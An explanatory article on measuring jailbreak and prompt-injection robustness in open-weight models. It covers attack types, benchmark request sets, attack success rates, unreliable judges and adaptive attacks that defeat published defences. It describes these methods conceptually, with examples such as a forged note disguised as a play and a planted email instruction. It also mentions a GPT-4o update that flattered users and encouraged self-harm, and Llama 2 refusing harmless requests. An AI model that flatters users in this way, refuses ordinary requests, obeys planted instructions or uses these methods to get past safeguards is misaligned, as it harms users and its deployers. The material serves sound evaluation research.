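# Variation in adversarial robustness across open-weight language models from different developers

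## Open-weight models and what adversarial robustness means

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published those numbers, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps to its intended behaviour when someone deliberately writes inputs to make it fail. It can differ widely between open-weight models of similar ability. For example, one company's model may refuse a prompt that another company's model answers in full.

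Open-weight models are usually not open source in the strict sense, though many people call them that, as Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing weights, does in *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!* (2025). Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for. Outsiders can examine the finished weights but usually cannot see the training data, which makes it hard to explain why one model resists attack better than another.

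### Downloading a model and renting one

The leading US developers keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers. Customers send text and receive replies through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets programs communicate). Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was first offered the same way. When Willison tried the model on October 23, Moonshot provided it through an API and promised to release the weights by November 4 (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Moonshot released them on November 4, according to Raschka (2026) in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Anyone with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot, which could previously have turned customers away or changed the model overnight.

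Publishing a model's weights can help its developer commercially. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, suggested that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond Moonshot's own machines. Open weights can also meet customers' needs. Amazon (2026), announcing its open-weight model Ergo, reported that customers wanted to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data.

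Some people use open-weight models through companies that host them and charge for access, rather than downloading them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists seven API platforms that offered the model from the day of its release. In practice, once the weights are released, the developer no longer decides who runs the model or what other software they run with it.

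The protections around a model matter a good deal. A company that sells access to a model usually adds system-level safeguards, meaning filters and classifiers that screen what users send and what the model returns. It can also check who its customers are and cut off those who break its terms. Downloaded weights come with none of these protections. A developer may publish a filter alongside its model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially switch the filter off.

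The developer also loses the ability to withdraw a flawed model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same for its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over three million downloads a month. A developer can publish a better version, but anyone who has the old one can keep using it.

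### How training produces refusals

Once the filters are gone, only what training put into the weights remains. Training has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments from sources such as websites, books and computer code. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. A model that has only been pretrained has no settled habit of refusing anything. If someone asks it about picking locks, it continues with text that would plausibly come next, which may well be an answer.

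Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers typically start with example conversations in which the reply does what the user asked, or declines if the request is harmful, and adjust the model's weights to make such replies more likely. They then commonly have people or another model score alternative replies, and train the model further to produce high-scoring replies more often. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency rather than the result of checking a list of forbidden topics. The model generalises, with varying success, from the many refusals of harmful requests in its training data to requests that look similar.

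Attacks can work because post-training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it learned in pretraining in place, so a request that looks unlike the post-training examples may not trigger a refusal. Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining text. Casper and colleagues interpret the research as showing that this works better for whole technical fields, such as the biology relevant to weapons, than for simple dispositions like refusing harmful requests. Refusals therefore depend mostly on post-training, and each developer chooses how much of it to do. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety post-training specifically because its weights would be public.

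### Jailbreaks, agent hijacking and attack success rate

A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Suppose a student asks for a forged doctor's note to excuse a missed class, and the model declines. The student then asks for a short play in which a doctor reads such a note aloud, including the letterhead, and the model writes it. Both prompts ask for essentially the same note, but the second presents it as part of a play.

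Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, targets agents, which are models that can use tools such as email and a calendar to carry out a task in several steps. The attacker plants instructions in data that the agent will read. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message might tell any AI assistant to book the meeting room for Friday noon. If the agent makes the booking, the sender has hijacked it. Unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, the user here is the victim and may never learn that anything happened.

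The usual measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that succeeded:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks attempted

If a tester sends 200 disguised requests for the doctor's note and the model writes it 30 times, the ASR is 30/200, or 15%. A lower ASR means the model is more robust. For hijacking, testers often count scenarios instead of requests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, runs agents in a simulated workplace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the ASR is the percentage of scenarios in which an attack got the agent to perform the attacker's task.

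For jailbreaks, the ASR should be reported alongside how often the model complies with a plain request. A model that writes the forged note when simply asked has no refusal to break, and a tester who measured only the effect of the jailbreak would miss this. CAISI therefore reports compliance both with and without a jailbreak. Compliance without a jailbreak shows how much the model's safeguards cover, and compliance with one shows how well they resist attack. A developer can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

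"Robustness" also has an older meaning in machine learning that is easy to confuse with this one. Image-recognition researchers found that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make a program mistake one object for another. Robustness came to mean accuracy on slightly altered inputs. For text, researchers might misspell a few words in a favourable film review or swap in synonyms, then check whether the model still recognises the review as favourable. Such tests measure whether the model's answers stay correct, not whether someone can get forbidden content out of it.

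Some leaderboards use "robustness" for both properties, so a high score may not measure resistance to jailbreaks at all. A model that reads garbled spelling easily is robust in the older sense, but that ability may also let it understand and answer a harmful request that someone has garbled to get past its refusals. From here on, "robustness" means resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking unless stated otherwise.

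### Who publishes open-weight models

As of December 2026 the main developers are in China and the United States, with one in France.

| Country | Developer | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| China | Alibaba | Qwen series, including Qwen3.8-27B (August 2026) |
| China | DeepSeek | DeepSeek series, including R1 and V4 Pro |
| China | Moonshot AI | Kimi series, including K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
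| China | Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI | GLM series, including GLM-5.2 (June 2026) and GLM-5.3 |
| United States | OpenAI | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| United States | Google | Gemma series |
| United States | Meta | Llama series; Muse Spark Open (October 2026) |
| United States | Microsoft | Phi series |
| United States | Nvidia | Nemotron series, including Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| United States | Amazon | Ergo (December 2026) |
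| France | Mistral | Mistral series, including Mistral Large 4 |

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka compared models on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that puts releases from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points. Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, the best publicly available closed model, had 368. Kimi was about three months behind the closed frontier, and Ergo was about six months behind.

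In Amazon's own comparison, Ergo beat Kimi K3.1 Pro on all three of the company's private tests but lost to it on eight of the nine public benchmarks. A firm's private tests of its own product are weaker evidence than public benchmarks, so Chinese models still lead, though narrowly. They also lead in use. Mozilla found that seven of the ten models handling the most text in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, were Chinese-built with open weights.

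These show why government testers have paid particular attention to the robustness of Chinese models, though none of them measures robustness. A business that wants the most capable model it can run itself will probably end up with a Chinese one.

Developer and country are also less clear-cut categories than the table suggests, because anyone may modify an open-weight model and publish the result. According to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the Hugging Face platform, developers have built more than 170,000 models on top of Alibaba's Qwen. 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), which covers the platform's previous survey, reports that most American releases with over 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of the year were Chinese models that someone had retrained, compressed, converted or adapted to particular chips. Post-training done in China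 may therefore account for some of an American release's refusals, or for its lack of them.

In the same survey, among models of known size, those with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with over 100 billion account for 1%. Comparisons of flagship models therefore leave out most of what people download, though downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used.

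### Why prompts matter when anyone can edit the weights

Measuring how well open-weight models resist hostile prompts can seem pointless, because anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals by further training or direct editing. Thousands of models with their safeguards already removed are also available to download.

Whether prompt-based tests measure the relevant risk of an open-weight model depends on who is attacking. If a bank runs the model behind its customer help page, the bank holds the weights and has no wish to remove the refusals, while its customers can attack the model only through prompts. Similarly, if a law firm's agent reads documents sent by the other side, someone can plant an instruction in a contract but cannot alter the firm's copy of the model. For deployers like these, prompt-based tests measure the kind of attack they face.

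There are many such deployers. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of respondents used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Security, privacy or compliance was a challenge with open models for 26%, just behind the 27% who named the cost of computing. Deployers can add their own filters, but CAISI tested GLM-5.2 and other Chinese open-weight models without any, on its own servers, because that is how they would run if a user simply hosted them. It ran the same security tests on closed American models with their developers' safeguards switched on, so a gap between an open and a closed model in those results partly reflects the filters.

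Someone who holds the model and wants to misuse it will use the easiest method available, which may not be prompting. A high ASR therefore shows that misuse is easy, but a low ASR shows only that prompting is hard, because removing the model's refusals may take little effort. A model with excellent scores may be a sound choice for the bank and still do nothing to stop a determined criminal. For this reason, CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

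Developers' own statements do little to help a buyer compare models. Meta reports "strong safeguards" for Muse Spark Open based on its own evaluation. According to CAISI, Z.ai reported no results for GLM-5.2 on either safeguards or agent security. Most of the evidence available for comparison comes from outside testers, who use different attacks and different rules for counting a success. It is therefore unclear how large the differences between developers are, whether they are real or a product of the testing, and what causes them.

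## How robustness tests attack a model

Every jailbreak test combines a set of harmful requests, a way of disguising them, a target model with fixed settings, and a limit on the number of attempts. The same model can have a different attack success rate if a tester changes its settings or any other part of the test.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, set out the sequence formally. The tester starts with a harmful request, P, that the model would normally refuse, and transforms it into a disguised prompt, T(P). The model M returns a response, R = M(T(P)). A judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, then decides whether the response does what the original request wanted:

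Judge(R, P) = true or false

The judge assesses the response against the original request, P, rather than the disguised version, T(P), because the disguise may have changed the wording beyond recognition. If a request for a forged doctor's note was disguised as a request for a play, the attack succeeds only if the play contains the note.

### Public sets of harmful requests

Research groups used to choose their own requests and scoring rules. In *HarmBench* (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues counted at least nine different set-ups in earlier work, which made the results almost impossible to compare. Their own benchmark, also called HarmBench, was one of three that became common reference points. The other two were StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues published in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), and *JailbreakBench* (2024), by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues.

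| Set | Harmful requests | Harm categories | Builders' institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (February 2024) | 510, of which 110 include an image | Seven, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and copyright | University of Illinois, Center for AI Safety, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley, Microsoft |
| StrongREJECT (February 2024) | 313 | Six, including violence, disinformation, hate and non-violent crime | UC Berkeley |
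| JailbreakBench (April 2024) | 100, plus 100 harmless counterparts | Ten, including malware, fraud, privacy and physical harm | University of Pennsylvania, ETH Zurich, EPFL, Sony AI |

Mazeika and colleagues based HarmBench's requests on the usage policies of four AI companies. A hundred of the requests come with background material, such as a profile of an invented voter whom the model must persuade of a falsehood, so a search engine could not easily supply the same answer. The team reserved 410 requests for final testing and told developers not to tune their attacks or defences on them. Compliance relies on trust because the whole set is public.

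Souly and colleagues built StrongREJECT because earlier sets contained poor-quality requests. In AdvBench, a popular set of 520 requests written by a language model, 24 asked for bomb-making instructions. Another set included a question about whether the user's symptoms meant cancer, without listing any symptoms. For StrongREJECT, they kept only distinct requests that the major providers' models refused and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes responses easy to grade, but it also means that a high score shows weak refusals, not that the model can provide dangerous information that is otherwise hard to find.

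JailbreakBench took 18% of its requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so a model's results on the three sets are not independent evidence. JailbreakBench also pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on related topics. For example, it pairs a request for a fake charity's business plan with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. Llama 2, an early open-weight model from Meta, refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, another early open-weight model, refused 9%. Some of Llama 2's apparent robustness therefore came from refusing requests on certain topics even when they were harmless.

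Testers still used these sets in 2025 and 2026. Cisco drew on HarmBench to test DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, and *Illusory Safety* (2025) used StrongREJECT's requests and judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still presents HarmBench as a standard benchmark. Others use only part of a set. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues scored responses with StrongREJECT's instructions but took their 50 requests from AdvBench. CAISI wrote its own requests and keeps them private.

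### Types of attack

Xu and colleagues sort the published ways of disguising a request into seven types:

- Template attacks start from complete, ready-made prompts and try many variations of them.
- Strategy attacks rely on persuasion that a person has designed, such as presenting the request as part of a legitimate job.
- Shuffling attacks alter the surface of the text, for example its spacing or word order, while leaving it readable.
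- Flaw-based attacks exploit a gap in a particular model's training, such as weak coverage of a less common language.
- Model-based attacks use a second language model to write and revise the prompts.
- Multi-turn attacks build up to the request over a conversation.
- Probability-based attacks use numbers from inside the model to search for text that makes a harmful answer more likely. The text they find often looks like gibberish.

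Probability-based attacks usually need access to the weights, which the attacker always has when the model is open-weight. To attack the bank's help page, for example, the attacker could search for a working prompt on a private copy of the same model, with no limit on attempts and nobody watching, and then send that prompt to the bank. Prompts found this way sometimes work on other models too. When Chao and colleagues tried strings they had optimised on Vicuna against OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5, 47% succeeded.

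### Settings and the number of attempts

The target's configuration includes its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), the maximum length of its replies and its temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change the measured success rate by up to 30% under the keyword-based scoring common in earlier work.

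CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommends and the same compressed version of the weights that Z.ai appears to serve to users. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's published capability results to check that its own set-up was not distorting the model's behaviour.

Many testers set the temperature to zero, as Cisco and Chao and colleagues did, so that the model gives nearly the same reply each time. This makes a test repeatable, but people often run models at higher temperatures, where a prompt that fails once may succeed on another try. Nguyen and colleagues show how quickly the chances add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

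1 − (1 − p)^K

With p = 1%, a single attempt almost always fails, but 90 attempts succeed at least once about 60% of the time.

The same team tested this on a small version of Llama 2 by sending 50 harmful requests with no disguise. None succeeded on a single attempt, but with 100 attempts each at a common default temperature, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, according to the team's StrongREJECT-based judge. A rough manual check put the figure at about 42%. A refusal rate from single attempts can therefore greatly overstate how well a model resists repeated requests.

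The number of responses an attack may use can also change which attack looks best. On Vicuna, a rewriting attack with up to 25 responses per request succeeded 64% of the time, against 32% for a science-fiction template with one response. When both had five responses, the rewriting attack succeeded 16% of the time and the template 66%. The rewriting attack also had only one of its five starting points in the second comparison, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The team did not repeat the runs.

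### Plain requests and fixed templates

Attacks can be roughly ordered by how much effort the attacker makes. The simplest is an undisguised request, which gives a baseline for the others.

The next step up is a fixed public template, a prompt into which the tester inserts each request. Templates are easy to run and give every model the same test, but a single template may show only whether a model has a particular weakness. Chao and colleagues ran the most popular template from a jailbreak-sharing website against four models. It succeeded on 90% of requests to Vicuna and on none to Llama 2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The researchers thought OpenAI had probably blocked this template because it was so well known.

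A single technique can reveal a large gap between models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025) reports that "a common jailbreaking technique" got one DeepSeek model to answer 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American reference models.

### The best of many public jailbreaks

A tester can instead try many public jailbreaks on each model and report the result for the one that works best. CAISI does this with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each sent in a single message. Many cybersecurity tasks have both legitimate and criminal uses, so CAISI wrote requests with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It first sends the requests without a jailbreak, then tries 30 public jailbreaks and reports the compliance rate for the most effective one on that model. CAISI also measures how much relevant detail the responses contain,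 because a jailbreak may produce a useless answer.

Another tester might use the same 30 jailbreaks and report their average. The two methods can give very different results. In this invented example, each model receives 30 requests under each jailbreak, or 900 attempts in all.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with the most effective jailbreak | 27 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Successes with each of the next 27 jailbreaks | 3 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
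| Successes with each of the last 2 jailbreaks | 0 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Average success rate | 108 of 900, or 12% | 180 of 900, or 20% |
| Success rate with the best jailbreak | 90% | 20% |

Model A looks more robust than Model B on average, but the right jailbreak gets it to answer nine in ten requests, and no jailbreak works that well on Model B.

In JailbreakBench, four attacks had success rates of 0%, 0%, 3% and 90% against Llama 2, and 69%, 80%, 89% and 90% against Vicuna. Llama 2's average is much lower, at 23% compared with 82%, but the two models tie at 90% if each is judged by the most successful attack against it.

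The best-attack figure is usually a better guide to risk than the average, because the average describes someone who picks a jailbreak at random, while most determined attackers can try several and share what works. However, adding jailbreaks to the collection can raise the best-attack figure but never lower it, so a best-of-30 result is not comparable with a best-of-300 result. With only 30 requests, each one also moves the rate by more than three percentage points, and the most successful jailbreak may have ranked first partly by luck.

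A tester can keep luck from inflating the result by choosing the jailbreak on one set of requests and measuring it on another. CAISI does this in its agent-hijacking test, where it uses separate development scenarios to select the best of 31 public attacks. CAISI doesn't mention such a split in its description of the cyber test, so the rates from that test may be slightly too high.

### Attacker models, conversations and people

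Unlike the attacks so far, which come from a list, an adaptive attack changes in response to the target. In the simplest automated version, an attacker model writes a disguised prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. Chao and colleagues ran one such method, PAIR, with up to 30 parallel attempts of three rounds each. It succeeded on 69% of requests to Vicuna, after 34 queries on average, and on none of the requests to Llama 2.

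On Vicuna, PAIR did worse than the fixed template, which reached 90%. A more effortful attack is not guaranteed to be stronger, and a low success rate with one attacker model may mean only that the attacker was weak. In its hijacking tests, CAISI plots the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of attacks tried, over five independent runs. Unlike a single final rate, this plot shows how many attacks a model withstands before the success rate rises.

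Multi-turn escalation spreads an attack across a conversation. The attacker might start with a harmless question on the same subject and move gradually towards the real request, building on the model's earlier answers. The attacker also learns more about what the model will accept from each reply, so testers need to state how many turns they allowed. CAISI's 30 cyber requests are single-turn, so they cannot detect a model that refuses at first but complies in a longer conversation.

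People are still the most inventive attackers, and testers sometimes recruit them through competitions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) held one with more than 500 participants for *The Attacker Moves Second*. On a selected set of scenarios, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, so this compares one search method with a large crowd rather than a typical person. Competitions are also hard to repeat, because the next participants will have different skills and will have learned from the previous competition.

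### Why fixed lists go stale

Once a list of attacks is public, developers can block them or train models to refuse them. Chao and colleagues published their successful prompts partly so that developers could use them as training data. After the release, the success rate of their optimised strings on OpenAI's models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched the weakness.

By 2026 the older lists barely separated some leading models. Ubicloud, a cloud provider, reported that three of the four models it tested refused 96% to 99% of HarmBench requests and resisted all of JailbreakBench's stored prompts from two attack methods. A vendor's blog is not the strongest evidence, but the result fits Xu and colleagues' observation that attacks that once worked may fail on newer versions of the same model.

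A model that has learned to recognise the listed prompts gets the same low score as one that resists attacks in general. Fixed lists therefore favour developers who trained on them, whether deliberately or because the prompts were in data collected from the web. They also favour newer models, because a developer releasing weights in 2026 could train against every jailbreak published by then, while existing copies of a 2024 model stay the same. A difference between the two models' scores on an old list may reflect their release dates more than how much care their developers took.

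CAISI keeps its cyber requests private, which stops developers from training on them directly. But its jailbreaks are public, so a developer could still teach a model to recognise those jailbreaks whatever request they contain.

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested how misleading fixed lists can be by attacking 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team's automated attacks repeatedly generated candidate prompts, scored the results and used what worked to produce better candidates. For each defence, the team chose the method most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

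Three of the 12 defences train the model itself, so they would remain in downloaded weights. Meta SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions planted in data. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, failed on every HarmBench request the team tried, and StruQ, another defence against planted instructions, also failed in every case. All three had learned from examples of attacks, but that training did not generalise to attacks designed to get around it.

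Defences outside the model's weights did little better. The attack success rate against two methods that add or rearrange text in the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four filters that screen for malicious text, the most resistant still let through 71% of attacks.

These results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list is weak evidence of robustness, whichever developer's model achieves it. They can't be used to rank developers, because the team attacked add-on defences rather than comparing models as released, used different tests for different defences, and deliberately ignored the resources each attack needed.

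If a strong enough attack breaks almost every model, models may still differ in how much work the attack takes. In JailbreakBench, the most effective attack combined a hand-written prompt with an automated random search. It succeeded at nearly the same rate on Vicuna (89% of requests) and Llama 2 (90%), but needed an average of 2 queries for Vicuna and 25 for Llama 2. These averages don't include the work of preparing the prompt.

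## How answers are scored and when two rates can be compared

Success rates and query counts both depend on which replies count as successes. A test can produce thousands of replies, so testers usually use a program to classify them, and different programs can produce very different totals from the same replies.

### Ways of scoring a reply

The oldest method is keyword matching. The tester lists phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", then counts every reply that contains none of them as a success. This takes almost no computing and anyone can repeat it exactly, but a reply can omit those phrases and still give no help. Nguyen and colleagues saw this with an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Across three models, the attack succeeded on 96.0% of requests under keyword matching, but on only 2.7% when another model scored the replies using StrongREJECT's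 instructions. The team read 50 of Vicuna's replies and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

A classifier is a model trained to sort replies into categories. A refusal classifier recognises more wordings than a keyword list, but it still counts an evasive or muddled reply as a successful attack. Some early testers used classifiers designed to detect toxic language. Mu (2026) points out in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* that a toxic reply may not answer the request and that a harmful answer may use neutral language. HarmBench's own classifier, a retrained Llama 2, checks whether the reply carries out the specific behaviour requested.

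A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. JailbreakBench's instructions ask it for a single yes-or-no verdict. StrongREJECT uses a rubric, a set of separate criteria. The judge decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) ÷ 8

The "refusal" value is 1 if the reply refuses and 0 if it doesn't. Every refusal gets a final score of 0, and the most specific and convincing reply gets a 1. JADES, a newer method, splits the request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each one.

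Testers check all of these methods against human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect, and human labelers sometimes disagree. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), two people labeled the same small samples of replies and agreed on 85% of the replies from one model and 79% of those from another.

Mu compared six automated judges with human labels on two existing sets of replies. On a set of 400, JADES agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%. The other set, of 330 replies, leaves out refusals. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of these, but a judge that marked every reply as a failure would have agreed on 78%, because people had marked only 73 as successes. When JailbreakBench's judge marked a reply as a success, people agreed only 64.7% of the time.

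Both sets are in English, and the JADES team built the larger one, which may have favoured JADES. Mu also used the same Qwen model for every judge that needs a general-purpose model, so the results compare the judging methods rather than the judges as most testers run them.

### Why refusal and usefulness come apart

A reply can fall somewhere between refusing and helping. Bin Safi gave eight AI graders the same 900 replies from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to label as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Depending on the grader, the share labeled as something other than refusal ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share labeled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%.

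The lowest compliance figures came from small graders, which tended to label harmful answers as evasions. Many of these answers were written as fiction or history, and the grading instructions listed fiction and educational overviews as typical ways of evading a request. The smallest grader, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled none of 900 replies from Google's Gemma-3-12B as compliant. Its labels still matched the study's reference grader on 78% of the replies, because most were clear refusals.

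The choice between counting non-refusals and counting compliance can also change how two developers compare. Here are the results from three of the larger graders, for the same 900 attack prompts sent to each model:

| Grader | Qwen2.5-7B did not refuse | Gemma-3-12B did not refuse | Qwen2.5-7B complied | Gemma-3-12B complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.0% | 28.4% | 16.9% | 14.2% |
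| Claude Opus 5 | 58.7% | 32.6% | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.9% | 35.1% | 22.7% | 17.9% |

Alibaba's Qwen looks nearly twice as vulnerable as Google's Gemma when scored by non-refusals, but the two are fairly close when scored by compliance. Human labels on a small sample put compliance at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma, a difference too small to rank them. Bin Safi recommends publishing both rates and the number of replies under each label, so that readers can see when a grader hardly ever uses one of the labels.

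CAISI also measures how detailed replies are, because compliance alone doesn't show how much an attacker gains. Model graders decide whether a reply is "fully compliant", and a rubric written for each question measures the percentage of relevant keywords in the reply. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often lowered the relevant detail in its replies. Even the most effective jailbreak did so on the cyberattack requests.

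An attacker who gets past a refusal may therefore receive a poorer answer than the model would give to a plain question. CAISI doesn't say why the detail fell. Some of the jailbreaks may have prompted more refusals, which would lower the average without making any answer worse. Counting keywords also doesn't measure accuracy, because a reply can contain all the right terms and still be wrong.

### What an attack success rate estimates

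*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, all from Microsoft, 2026) argues that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. It compares the problem to a medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new drug and 40% on the old one. The new drug looks better, but if researchers followed its patients for two years and the old drug's patients for three, the two rates can't be compared, however many patients took part.

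An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of some underlying quantity, which statisticians call an estimand. Here it is the probability that an attack succeeds, and a threat model defines it. Chouldechova and colleagues give the threat model three parts:

- s, the true criterion for success. It settles whether a response R to a harmful request P really is undesirable, as an expert applying a clear policy would.
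- 𝒟, the range of harmful requests that matter, and how common each kind is.
- C, the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows and can do.

The estimand, α, is then

α = the probability that s(R, P) is true, for requests P from 𝒟 under conditions C

Testers can't observe α directly. They have a limited list of requests in place of 𝒟 and an imperfect judge, J, in place of s, so what they measure is

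ASR = the share of requests on the list for which J(R, P) is true

Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. The first, which they call conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the rates are meant to estimate (their estimands) must be worth comparing. This condition fails if one rate is based on a single attempt per request and the other on up to hundreds. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must be a good estimate of its estimand. A poor list of requests or an unreliable judge can violate this condition even when the estimands match.

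Chouldechova and colleagues found that a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues compared two success rates that don't measure the same thing. The study tested two attacks on a version of Llama 2. Generation Exploitation succeeded on 89% of requests, and GCG, which searches for strings of gibberish to add to the prompt, succeeded on 31%. But GCG got one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392 (eight under each of 49 settings), and a scoring model picked the most promising. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts.

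A partial repeat of the experiment tested how much the sampling settings mattered. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 replies rose as the settings became more random. In another test, a small Llama 2 model received each undisguised request 50 times at a very high temperature, and 83% of the requests got at least one reply that the judge counted as harmful. In a separate study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, but their similar results suggest that much of an elaborate attack's apparent strength can come from repetition.

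The requests may also be a poor measure of safety. That separate study's 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the study's ten requests about political activities. If a list contains requests like these, a developer whose model answers reasonable questions will look worse than one whose model avoids whole topics.

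### How judge errors create false differences

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its sensitivity is the share of truly successful attacks that it counts as successes, so low sensitivity means that it misses many. Its false-positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Together they determine the rate that the tester will see on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

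Suppose attacks on Model A and Model B both truly succeed 20% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its false-positive rate is 2% on Model A's replies and 12% on Model B's, perhaps because Model B often discusses a topic at length before declining.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True successes that the judge counts | 0.9 × 20% = 18% | 0.9 × 20% = 18% |
| Failures that the judge counts as successes | 2% × 80% = 1.6% | 12% × 80% = 9.6% |
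| Observed rate | 19.6% | 27.6% |

The eight-point gap comes entirely from the judge. Such a gap can appear even when the same judge scores both models and has the same overall accuracy on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a judge is 80% accurate on each of two systems whose true rates are both 50%, yet the observed rates are 46% and 60%.

If the tester knows both error rates for a model, rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

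true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For Model B, the corrected rate is (27.6% − 12%) ÷ (90% − 12%), or 20%. The correction needs human labels for each model's replies. It is unreliable if the judge is little better than guessing, because sensitivity and the false-positive rate are then almost equal and the observed rate barely depends on the true one.

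Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found that some judges' accuracy was close to chance. They attacked four open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba and compared the verdicts of four widely used judges with human labels. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. On replies to undisguised requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of the time for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

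These figures are far below the 88.3% that Mu measured for the same classifier, largely because the replies were harder to judge. People labelled only replies that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the obvious refusals. The labellers also counted partial help and unworkable instructions as harmful, a broader standard than some judges apply. The results therefore show that a judge's accuracy on difficult replies can depend on which developer's model wrote them, not that judges are wrong about half of all replies.

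### Rankings that change with the judge

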